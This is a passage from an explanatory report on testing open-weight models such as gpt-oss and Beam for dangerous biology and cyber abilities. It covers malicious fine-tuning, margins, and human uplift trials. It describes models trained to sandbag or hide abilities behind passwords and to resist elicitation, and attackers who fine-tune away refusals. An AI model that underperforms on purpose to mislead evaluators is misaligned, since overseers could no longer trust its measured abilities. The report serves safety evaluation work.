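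Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might not gain much by putting the missing data back, since its absence had so little effect. The comparison between the two models is weak evidence, because they may differ in other ways that affect their knowledge of biology. Halving a dataset is also much milder than the strict filter in *Deep Ignorance*, which removed every flagged document. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain gpt-oss on the material they had filtered out, and they acknowledge that doing so might have raised its scores.

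### What outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked for comments from SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates the dangerous capabilities of AI models. The reviewers saw a draft of the paper, details of the training data, and results from an earlier trial of the method on o4-mini. They commented before OpenAI had finished the work on gpt-oss, so it could still change the experiment. OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent.

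Some of the changes were important. METR (2025) reports that an early version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models' performance, and that OpenAI corrected it and retested every model. METR also asked for training data more like ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added the data on faulty protocols. Without that data, a low score might have shown only that the red team had not trained the models in the skill that mattered most.

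METR's review was narrow, however. Its recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, and OpenAI did not ask it to judge whether publishing the weights was wise. METR did not train the model, worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says it removed one reference at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

METR's main remaining concern was the danger threshold. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for "High" in biology before the test, but did not reveal them or explain how it chose them. It also said the decision was holistic and based on test results, risk models, available safeguards and other evidence. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss did worse than experts at debugging protocols, but cannot tell what score would have stopped the release.

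### How far the results support an inability argument

In the notation used for assurance cases, OpenAI's argument that gpt-oss was below the danger threshold has the form

*s*(*r*) ≤ *s*(o3) < *T*,

where *r* is the red team's version of gpt-oss and *T* is the threshold. The tests mostly support the first inequality. The second rests on OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3, and that judgement may not carry over. o3 is a closed model that OpenAI can monitor and withdraw. If the company's holistic process gave any weight to o3's safeguards, its verdict would be too lenient for a model with public weights.

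The case also depends heavily on the model being poor at debugging lab protocols. METR points out that o3 had already beaten OpenAI's expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, which measures this skill. TroubleshootingBench also tests much the same ability. A model that was poor at debugging might still make a dangerous difference to a beginner who could get help with failed experiments from a colleague or a training video.

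TroubleshootingBench is also small. OpenAI compared models and people on 52 questions, one for each protocol. Suppose a model tries each question once and solves 13, or 25%. If the questions are a random sample of the relevant kind, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 38%, which is above the experts' 36.4%. The human score is uncertain too, because only 12 experts took the test.

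Another weakness is that Wallace and colleagues did no malicious fine-tuning on the rival open-weight models, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This choice is cautious for the claim that gpt-oss added little risk, because a rival that matches fine-tuned gpt-oss without such training would probably do at least as well after it. Where gpt-oss scored higher, as on TroubleshootingBench, the comparison doesn't show how much of its lead would have remained if the rivals had been fine-tuned too.

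A small marginal risk also doesn't show that the absolute risk is small. Suppose the danger threshold is a score of 30%, the best open-weight model scores 14%, and each new release beats the previous best by 3 points. Every developer could truthfully say that its model added little risk, but the sixth release would score 32%. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

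Leaving out self-improvement was reasonable for gpt-oss, which did no better than o3 or o4-mini on OpenAI's tests of software engineering and AI research. It would be harder to defend for a model near the threshold. OpenAI could also have tested its prediction that a little extra training would not help, as it did for cybersecurity.

Finally, o3 is no longer a useful reference point for most new models, since even OpenAI's cheapest GPT-5.6 model now counts as "High" in biology. A model that does worse than o3 may still be safe to publish, but one that does better could be on either side of the threshold. The developer would then need to compare the model directly with people or with a stated threshold.

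### What current policies ask for

Few published policies describe in detail how a developer should test a fine-tunable model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for testing a helpful-only version of the model and for giving testers the same access attackers would have. The gpt-oss model card adds that tests of an open-weight release should cover a reasonable range of ways someone could modify the model, including fine-tuning. That leaves the developer to decide what range is reasonable and how much to spend.

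Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models, make a more specific proposal. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. It recommends unrestricted publication only if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and modified versions. It also says that auditors need full access to the weights and the model's internal activity, because an auditor who can only send prompts cannot test what happens when someone changes the weights.

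The framework applies only to models near the frontier, and its requirements increase with capability. Models that surpass the best closed ones would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while models well below the frontier would need only simplified tests. Developers would also have to repeat the relevant tests after significantly changing the training data, the training method, the model's tools or how they release it. The framework is voluntary, and Tse and colleagues say there is no consensus yet on how to manage the risks of open-weight models.

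They also argue that the danger threshold may need to be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, partly because an attacker can make a published model more capable than the released version. A developer that measures its own maliciously fine-tuned version has already accounted for much of this added capability, so lowering the threshold for the same reason would count it twice. A wider margin still makes sense because the developer cannot withdraw the model and some attackers may outdo its red team.

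### Four tiers of attacker

Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers. The last column of the table suggests how a developer could represent each tier in a test.

| Tier | What they can do | Suggested test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model with existing software and ready-made ways around its safeguards, without changing the weights | The released model with publicly known bypass methods |
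| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit the model on a single machine with public tools | A version whose refusals testers have removed cheaply |
| Professional teams | Train all the weights, build agents and optimise the whole system | A version with specialised training and purpose-built tools |
| Well-resourced actors | Draw on expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's own team | A version that uses the developer's best methods and data, with a budget to match |

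People in any tier can share their version of the model with the others, so the safety argument for published weights has to cover the strongest version that any of them might share. Tests for the lower tiers are still useful because they show how many people could produce a dangerous version and how soon.

OpenAI's assumed attacker falls between the framework's top two tiers. It has millions of dollars but cannot build a comparable model, whereas actors in the top tier have resources similar to a developer's. OpenAI's test also did not cover METR's example of a biology start-up that might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish its version, unintentionally giving attackers a more capable model. The top tier should therefore include companies with no harmful intentions.

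An attacker's resources are also not fixed. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that the outputs of stronger models can be used to train weaker ones.

### A specification for the test

The table compares the gpt-oss test with a stricter version that a developer could write down before starting. The stricter version, in the right-hand column, is a proposal that addresses the weaknesses described above, and no law or industry standard requires it.

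| Item | What OpenAI did | Stricter requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Assumed a seven-figure computing budget, without publishing its own spending | State the attacker's budget and report what the red team spent |
| Data | Used public, internal and computer-generated data | Add the material removed from pretraining, and outputs from the strongest available models |
| Tools | Gave the model a web browser or a computer terminal | Add specialist software and agents that divide up long tasks |
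| Inference effort | Tried repeated attempts and voting on some tests | Plot scores against the number of attempts on every important test |
| Domains | Fine-tuned for biology and cybersecurity | Cover every domain in which the developer has a danger threshold, or explain each omission with test results |
| Baselines | Compared the model with o3, untrained open-weight models and, in biology, people | Give the leading open-weight rival the same training, and include human scores in every domain |
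| Stopping rule | Used a separate set of exercises to decide when to stop the cybersecurity training | Fix the rule in advance and continue until extra spending brings little gain |
| Outside replication | Invited comments on the method and outside tests of the model | Let an independent team carry out its own fine-tuning before release |

Some of these requirements would be expensive. Fine-tuning just one rival model doubles part of the work, and many developers could not do it for every competing model. A reasonable compromise is to fine-tune only the rival that performed best before fine-tuning. A developer that relies only on an absolute threshold, and makes no claim about marginal risk, can leave rivals out.

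The stopping rule needs the most care, because a developer can make a model look safe by ending the training early. Suppose a red team measures the model each time it doubles its spending and gets the following invented results:

| Total spending | Score on the validation tests | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| $125,000 | 12% | – |
| $250,000 | 16% | 4 points |
| $500,000 | 18% | 2 points |
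| $1 million | 19% | 1 point |

Each doubling of the budget has raised the score by half as much as the one before. If that continued, an attacker with $4 million would reach 19.75%, and no budget would take the score above 20%. The developer could use this to justify a small allowance *d* for attackers who outspend the red team. If each doubling had instead added a steady 3 points, an attacker with $4 million would gain another 6 points, and stopping at $1 million would be hard to defend.

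The validation tests must be separate from the final ones. Otherwise the red team might choose a version that happened to do well on the final questions, or the developer might stop training when the score was conveniently low. The team should also keep its best version, since further training sometimes makes a model worse. A plateau shows only that one method has stopped helping, so the stopping rule should require the team to try at least one other method, which OpenAI did in cybersecurity.

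The developer should write down the danger threshold before the red team begins, and preferably publish it. As a compromise, METR suggests that companies that need to revise their thresholds when new tests appear could share each update with the public or outside reviewers before running any test that uses it. Reviewers could then check that the company had not moved the threshold after seeing the score.

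Outside teams can now try to replicate OpenAI's results for gpt-oss, because anyone can download the model and train it. To avoid helping attackers, OpenAI did not publish its maliciously fine-tuned versions and described its training only in general terms, so an outside team would have to develop its own method. A separate method has an advantage, because a team that copied OpenAI's procedure might also copy its oversights. But to affect the release, the team would have needed the weights, enough computing power and several weeks with the model before it was released on 5 August 2025.

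## How much a failed attempt to elicit a capability proves

OpenAI's red team tried several ways of making gpt-oss better at hacking, and none brought it up to o3's level. If another team trains a much stronger version, that single result will prove that the red team missed something. If the other team also fails, a third might still succeed with better data, more money or a new idea.

A single version that reaches the danger threshold *T* shows that a model is dangerous, but an inability argument has to cover every version that a realistic attacker could make. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out, which is called under-elicitation. A developer can use statistics to decide how much to conclude from the trials it ran, but not to check whether it ran the right kind of trial. Researchers have studied that second problem by hiding an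 ability in a model and checking which methods find it.

### What zero successes in 60 trials rules out

Suppose a red team gives a model one attempt at each of 60 tasks, and it solves none. If its true success rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

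A shortcut called the 3/*n* rule gives nearly the same answer, 3/60 or 5%. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. By this rule, the team would need about 300 straight failures to lower the limit to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

A success rate at the 4.9% limit would still matter, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. At that rate, 14 independent attempts give an even chance of at least one success, and 60 give a 95% chance. So a developer that has seen 60 failures cannot rule out that an attacker who repeated the same 60 attempts would probably succeed.

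The trials may also be less independent than they look. If the team used six tasks and made ten attempts at each, the model may have failed all ten attempts at a task for the same reason. If that happened on every task, the team has only six independent results, and the upper limit rises to 39%.

The limit also applies only to the kind of task the team sampled and the method it used. If the team only wrote prompts, the limit covers only what those prompts can achieve. Another 3,000 prompted trials would make it more precise but would not show what the model could do after fine-tuning.

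### Models with a known hidden ability

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Because the researchers had the password, they knew each model's full ability and could measure how much of it fine-tuning recovered without the password.

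The main tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining faults in code and answering multiple-choice exam questions. On tasks with long answers, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice exam took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others, as long as the researchers had locked the subject used for training.

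Training on poor demonstrations did not fully restore the locked model's performance. When a weaker model wrote the demonstrations, the locked model outperformed it but still scored well below what it achieved with the password on many tasks, and adding more demonstrations didn't help. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a real evaluation, in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude and then tested it for weapons-related and cyber abilities. Human demonstrations will have the same problem in any field where a model becomes better than the people writing them.

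Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, recovered most of the ability on the coding and fault-finding tasks. It did worse on maths, where the locked model was imitating a very weak model and so rarely produced a correct answer to reward. Zero successes in 60 trials may therefore be weaker evidence of inability than a developer would assume, because reinforcement learning has least to work with when a model succeeds so rarely.

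Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues made the problem harder in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), one of their two models had an ordinary password lock, and the other also had circuit breaking, which changed its internal activity as well as its answers when the password was missing. Fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability, but steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to a model's internal activity as it runs, did not.

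Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, offer an explanation for the failure of steering. They tested 11 password-locked models with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion weights, and found that the lock has a threshold. As they changed the relevant part of a model's internal activity, accuracy stayed at the locked level until the change was almost complete. Pushing past that point recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap between locked and honest performance, about as much as fine-tuning does. A red team that stops when extra effort brings no gain could therefore stop just before a jump in accuracy.

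These researchers all knew that their models had hidden capabilities. Evaluators usually don't know whether a model does, so Britain's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic ran a blind test, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless given a password, Cedar on a wide range of tasks and Oak only on capture-the-flag exercises. The other three were harmless, though the red team had given some of them odd habits to confuse the auditors.

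The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and confidently concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on a single correct demonstration of each task raised its scores above even those it reached with its password, which showed the auditors that they had misjudged it. They ran out of time before they could do the same for Oak on the capture-the-flag exercises, and finished with two of the five models classified correctly.

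When the researchers later ran the missing experiment, one demonstration raised Oak's score on those exercises by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13 points, so the training had apparently done more than undo the lock. The researchers also tried two easier forms of training. Demonstrations of other tasks unlocked Cedar but did almost nothing for Oak, and training the models to stop refusing harmful requests improved neither. Earlier studies had unlocked models by removing refusals, but Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training data much closer to the test.

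In an inability case, a low score from a helpful-only model, one whose refusals have been removed, may not reflect the model's full ability. The developer should also train the model on good examples of the task itself, as Taylor and colleagues recommend. In their study, fine-tuning raised even some harmless models' scores, by 10 points in one case, which misled auditors trying to catch underperformance. This isn't a problem for a developer arguing inability, who only needs the highest score the model can get and doesn't need to know why the earlier score was lower.

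These experiments probably make elicitation look easier than it is. The researchers inserted the locks themselves, mostly by briefly retraining finished models. In a toy experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) argues that success against an easily unlocked model is weak evidence about harder cases, and presents a model that withstands prompting and some kinds of further training. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained to underperform resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks.

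These results matter even if nobody suspects a published model of hiding its ability, because they show which methods can miss an ability known to be present. They cannot show how often this happens in ordinary models, which have no password to reveal the true score. They also cover only abilities a model already has, while an attacker may add new ones.

### Tampering tests as a more cautious estimate

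Most evaluators look for dangerous abilities by searching for prompts that reveal them. Changing the model directly is a more severe test. Che, Casper and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They took 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that researchers had trained to unlearn hazardous biology, and attacked each one in five ways that used only prompts and six that altered its weights or internal activity.

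The table gives scores on the WMDP biology questions for the original model and four of the eight unlearning methods. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

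Testing the second model only with prompts would have suggested that it knew almost nothing about the subject, and more questions would have made that wrong conclusion look more certain. Fine-tuning recovered most of the missing knowledge with at most 128 examples and 16 weight updates. TAR resisted fine-tuning best, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model often had trouble writing fluently.

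On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. Britain's AI Security Institute then supplied a private prompt attack that the researchers running the main experiments had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. A developer could therefore use a fine-tuning test as a cautious estimate of what undiscovered prompts might achieve.

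It is still not an upper bound. The private attack beat fine-tuning on five versions, and on the original Llama model, prompting reached 75% while tampering reached 71%. The count of 64 out of 65 also overstates the evidence, since almost all the versions were snapshots from eight training runs on one small model. More fundamentally, the highest score covers only the 11 attacks somebody tried, and an attacker could train for thousands of steps instead of 16 or invent a twelfth method. Casper and colleagues add that the results of a fine-tuning attack can depend on its settings and data, and that testing every combination would cost too much.

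More attacks of the same type may add little evidence. Che and colleagues found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked, which suggests that many of the attacks exploit the same weaknesses. Combining attacks of different types gave better predictions. With four attacks as predictors, including tampering attacks raised the correlation with the worst prompt attack from 0.77 to 0.83. A red team with a limited budget should therefore choose methods that differ from one another.

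Che and colleagues compare tampering tests to the safety factors engineers use when they design a building to carry several times its expected load. The comparison suits a closed model that customers can only prompt, because the tester can do things to the model that customers can't. It doesn't suit a fine-tunable model, because attackers can fine-tune it too. The test then only matches the expected load, and the developer has to find a safety margin somewhere else.

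### How fixed weights become more useful

The score a developer reports at release also goes out of date, because people write better software for running the model, collect better training data and find more efficient ways to use both. Kaunismaa and colleagues showed that people can also train an old model on the answers of a newer, stronger one.

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker could gain from a model that was already public. Their agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight programming model, and solved 58% of a set of capture-the-flag exercises on the first attempt. They assumed the attacker could learn only from whether the agent solved each exercise, without outside data or a stronger model.

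They raised performance by more than 40% relative to that baseline, to at least 81%, using eight hours on one H100 processor, which cost less than $36. Four of the five approaches they tried left the model's weights unchanged, for example by allowing more attempts or having the model revise its instructions after a failure. In the fifth, they fine-tuned the model on 33 of its own successful solutions, and it improved on exercises it had not seen.

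Gains were largest where the attacker could start again after each failure, as with a private copy of software, and smaller where the attacker had only one chance, as with many live systems. A safety case that covers both kinds of target therefore needs a separate allowance for each.

The exercises came from a competition for high-school students, and the final test used only 36 of them, so the 40% figure may not carry over to serious attacks. It also doesn't measure progress over time, because the methods were available when the experiment began. It does show that a standard test can greatly underestimate the capability that $36 can buy. Wei and colleagues list the number of attempts that published cyber evaluations allowed: 10 for OpenAI's o1 in a joint British and American government test, 12 for o3 and o4-mini, and 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They recommend increasing the number and length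 of attempts until the score stops improving, and publishing evidence that it has stopped.

Casper and colleagues call it a "capability overhang" when a simple change brings out more ability than the standard tests measured. They say researchers do not yet understand these overhangs well in open-weight models.

### Choosing a margin and an expiry date

A developer can allow for better-funded and later attackers by leaving a gap between the measured score and the danger threshold. A gap set as a percentage of the score, such as the 40% that looks reasonable given the result from Wei and colleagues, gives no protection if the model solved nothing, because 40% of zero is zero. The developer should at least apply the percentage to the upper statistical limit on the score. For zero successes in 60 trials, that would raise the limit from 4.9% to 6.8%.

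A margin can cover more of what the red team already did, such as extra spending on the same training, but it can't sensibly cover a type of attack the red team left out. In the representation-rerouting example, the gap between prompting and fine-tuning was 38 percentage points. A developer that added a margin of that size to every score could hardly release anything, so running the missing test is more practical.

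To allow for later attackers, the developer also needs an estimate of how fast people will improve the model. Let *u* be the upper limit on the red team's score, *d* the allowance for stronger attackers on release day, and *g* the expected gain per year. The argument holds for

*t* = (*T* − *u* − *d*) / *g* years.

In the Wren example, *T* was 30%, *u* was 18% after the larger test, and *d* was 10 percentage points, which left 2 points to spare. If better tools and data add 3 points a year, the case expires after eight months, or after four months if they add 6 points a year.

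The developer could estimate *g* by retesting one of its older models on exercises that have stayed private. If Wren's predecessor scored 8% on release and scores 14% two years later with current tools and training methods, it has gained 3 points a year. But one model's history is weak evidence about another's, and progress may come in jumps, so the case should list events that would end it early, such as a new training method that adds more than 2 points in the developer's own tests.

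A developer that hosts its model can act on an expiry date. Before the date arrives, the developer can repeat the tests with the latest methods, perhaps using a shared toolkit such as the one Hossain and colleagues built. If the model still scores low enough, the developer extends the date. Otherwise, the developer can add safeguards, restrict fine-tuning or withdraw the model.

If the weights are public, copies of the model keep working after the safety case expires. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model was getting more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it. An expired case can still be useful as a warning to defenders and as a reason not to rely on the old result when judging the next release.

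The margin on release day therefore has to cover the whole period in which the model could matter. If Wren's developer wanted its case to last five years at 3 points a year, it would need 15 points for future gains on top of the 10 for stronger attackers. The upper limit on the red team's score would then have to be below 5%. Wren's is 18%, so the developer could not publish the model on this argument. A model that solved none of 60 exercises would only just qualify, with an upper limit of 4.9%. No fixed margin is enough if the gains continue indefinitely. The claim that attackers will have moved on to better models by then is an argument about marginal risk, and it depends on what other developers release.

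A developer can get some of the benefit of an expiry date by delaying the release of a model's weights. Casper and colleagues describe staged deployment, in which a developer widens access gradually and watches for unexpected uses before releasing the weights. For example, it could host the model with fine-tuning for six months and invite outside teams to beat the red team's score. If one of them did, the developer could still withhold the weights. The trial would miss any method that the hosted service did not allow, and attackers could start using those methods once the weights were released.

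## Human trials and expert comparisons: from test scores to real harm

The margins and expiry dates in the previous section compare a test score with a danger threshold, so they are useful only if a higher score on the proxy task means a greater chance of real harm. This link has become hard to defend in biology, because models now beat experts on written tests while beginners who use them still mostly fail at practical work.

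### What each kind of test measures

A developer could run any of the tests in the table to find out whether Model A, the one trained on cookbooks, would enable a beginner to make a wedding cake.

| Kind of test | Baking example | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question test | The model answers a quiz about cakes | The model's knowledge | Whether a beginner would know what to ask |
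| Agent task | The model scales up a recipe with a spreadsheet | Whether the model can complete one step on a computer | Work done by hand |
| Planning exercise | Beginners write a baking plan with the model's help | Whether people can get complete instructions out of the model | Whether the plan would work |
| Laboratory trial | Beginners bake with the model's help | Whether people can do the work | Getting the equipment, avoiding notice and using the result |

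A model may greatly improve people's performance on one step of a task without helping any more of them complete it. Suppose 20 of 100 beginners can find a good recipe by themselves, and 5 have the skill to bake it. If the two abilities are unrelated, about 1 of the 100 will succeed unaided, and a model that gives everyone the recipe will raise that to 5. But if the 5 skilled bakers are all among the 20 who can find the recipe, 5 will succeed with or without the model. A test of recipe-finding would show the same fivefold uplift in both cases, from 20 people to 100.

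### Beam's test scores and its planning trial

Different kinds of evidence about Reflection AI's open-weight model, Beam, diverge widely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares it with 12 other open-weight models on four written biology tests from SecureBio.

| Test | Beam | Expert reference | Beam's rank out of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 61% | 31% | 1st |
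| Virology troubleshooting | 52% | 21.1% | Joint 3rd |
| Routine molecular biology | 48.5% | 33% | 8th |
| Advanced research problems | 37.9% | 14% | 8th |

In the first three tests, each question lists between four and ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks exactly the right set, so guessing earns very little. The experts on the pathogen test answered questions matched to their own fields, but all 13 models still beat the expert reference, and the lowest scored 48.3%. If a developer had set its danger threshold at expert level, all of these models would have exceeded it.

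Beam did less well on two agent tasks, each with ten cases, and came eleventh in both. On one, it succeeded in 23 of 28 completed attempts. On the other, it scored 27.9% on average, or 51.6% counting only its best attempt at each case. The higher score is more relevant to an attacker who can check the model's work and try again.

Reflection then ran a planning exercise with 20 people who had no scientific education. Ten used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model, without knowing which model they had. They had five hours to write a plan for a dangerous biological project, using only the model. A specialist marked each plan against 14 weighted criteria and gave some extra credit for how far the plan got through the necessary sequence of steps.

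The mean score was 0.4 for Beam users and 6.6 for Kimi K3 users. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero, so both medians were zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, which was about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the group's mean would have been about 1.1.

Several factors may explain why these results differ from those of the written tests. Recognising correct statements is easier than producing a complete plan, and experts wrote the test questions, whereas the participants had to think of their own. Beam's users may also have done worse because their model refused more often. In a separate test, the finished Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. An attacker could remove this difference by fine-tuning.

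SecureBio reports a clear case of refusals hiding a model's ability. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the molecular biology questions but did better on the ones it answered than the other models in the comparison, though those questions may have been easier.

### What ten people per group can detect

Reflection acknowledges that its result is not statistically significant and that one person could change a group's average. It nevertheless concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors", which a trial of this size cannot support.

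Suppose another developer gives ten novices a model and ten others only a search engine, and counts how many in each group write a workable plan. If nobody in the search-engine group succeeds, at least five of the ten model users must succeed before the difference is significant at the usual 5% level (on a two-sided Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups). With four successes, the *p*-value is 0.087, and with five it is 0.033. The chance of seeing five or more successes depends on the true success rate with the model:

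| True success rate with the model | Chance that the trial finds a significant difference |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 70% | 95% |

This chance is the trial's statistical power. A model that enabled one in five novices to do something they otherwise couldn't would be alarming, but this trial would miss that effect 97 times out of 100. Detecting smaller effects takes far more people. By a standard approximation, a trial needs about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%.

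Reflection's exercise also had no group without AI, so its scores can't show how much either model helped. If people with a search engine would have averaged zero, both models gave some help, but if they would have averaged 5, Kimi K3 helped a little and Beam made people do worse. Comparing two models can still support a claim about marginal risk.

The exercise does put a loose upper limit on Beam's uplift, since a model cannot have enabled more people to succeed than succeeded with it. None of the ten Beam users came close to a complete plan. By the method used earlier for 60 failed trials, zero successes out of ten is compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%.

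For an inability claim, the Kimi K3 user who scored 56 matters more than the two medians, because one capable user is enough to defeat the claim. A sensible next step would be to find out whether that person would have done as well without AI.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on practical work comes from a randomised trial that the non-profit Active Site ran between June and August 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus, with goals but no instructions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the funders, none of whom had authority over the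 design.

One group of 76 participants had internet access with every AI tool blocked. The other group, of 77, also had the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. The staff who marked the work did not know which group it came from.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. In percentage points, the range is roughly from 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better.

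The trial did not show that the models gave no uplift, even though the difference was not significant. "Not significant" means that chance alone could easily have produced the result, which is often the case when a trial is too small, even if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues had planned for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%. Because so few people finished, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

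Other measures suggest that the models did help somewhat:

- In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.059), but reached it among people who attended nearly every session.
- The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.
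- A statistical model that combined all five tasks estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect was positive.

The last estimate is more informative than the main result because it uses more of the data, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing that few people had finished. It also describes one task at a time. The same model gave a 1.3-fold increase for completing the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

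RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* had a similar problem in cybersecurity. Half of its participants had AI tools, and the researchers compared people at several skill levels. Most estimates of uplift were not significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI, which left little room for a difference to appear. A task that almost nobody can finish is a poor measure of how much AI helps, unless the researchers also record partial progress, as Hong and colleagues did.

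### Why novices did better at a computer than in a laboratory

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects on computer-based biology tasks. Novices had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The study was small. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds did the written tests, and 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience did the long computer tasks.

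The models often scored higher alone than the novices who used them. The Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on the virology test, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. Much of the models' knowledge therefore did not reach the users.

Laboratory work further reduced the benefit of using the models. Hong and colleagues found that models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. An expert might have noticed these errors, but novices could not tell good advice from bad. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because video shows how to handle equipment better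 than text does. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

Some of this could change without further training of the models. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, and the group had only four hours of general instruction in using AI. Someone could also build software that checks a model's answers before a novice sees them. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk.

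The trial was easier than a real project in other ways. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks, and simplified some of them. A real attacker would have to arrange all of this without attracting attention. But the trial was also harder in some ways, because participants had only eight weeks and could not study in the evenings.

### Looking for newer trials

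Britain's AI Security Institute has reported stronger effects. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, and that the institute checked feasibility in a real laboratory. The institute also says that novices with AI can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks. That need not conflict with the Hong trial, because a high success rate with AI shows uplift only if fewer people succeed without it, and more than half of the trial's internet group mastered cell culture, a task the researchers had expected to be hard.

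Nobody seems to have published a randomised laboratory trial with models released in 2026. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. Practical difficulties explain part of the delay. Luca Righetti, a senior researcher on the Hong trial, writes in a post for METR (2026) that the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. He thinks the shortage of people who can run such trials matters more than the money, since a trial costs about as much as developing a leading biology test.

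### Results that would support or defeat an inability claim

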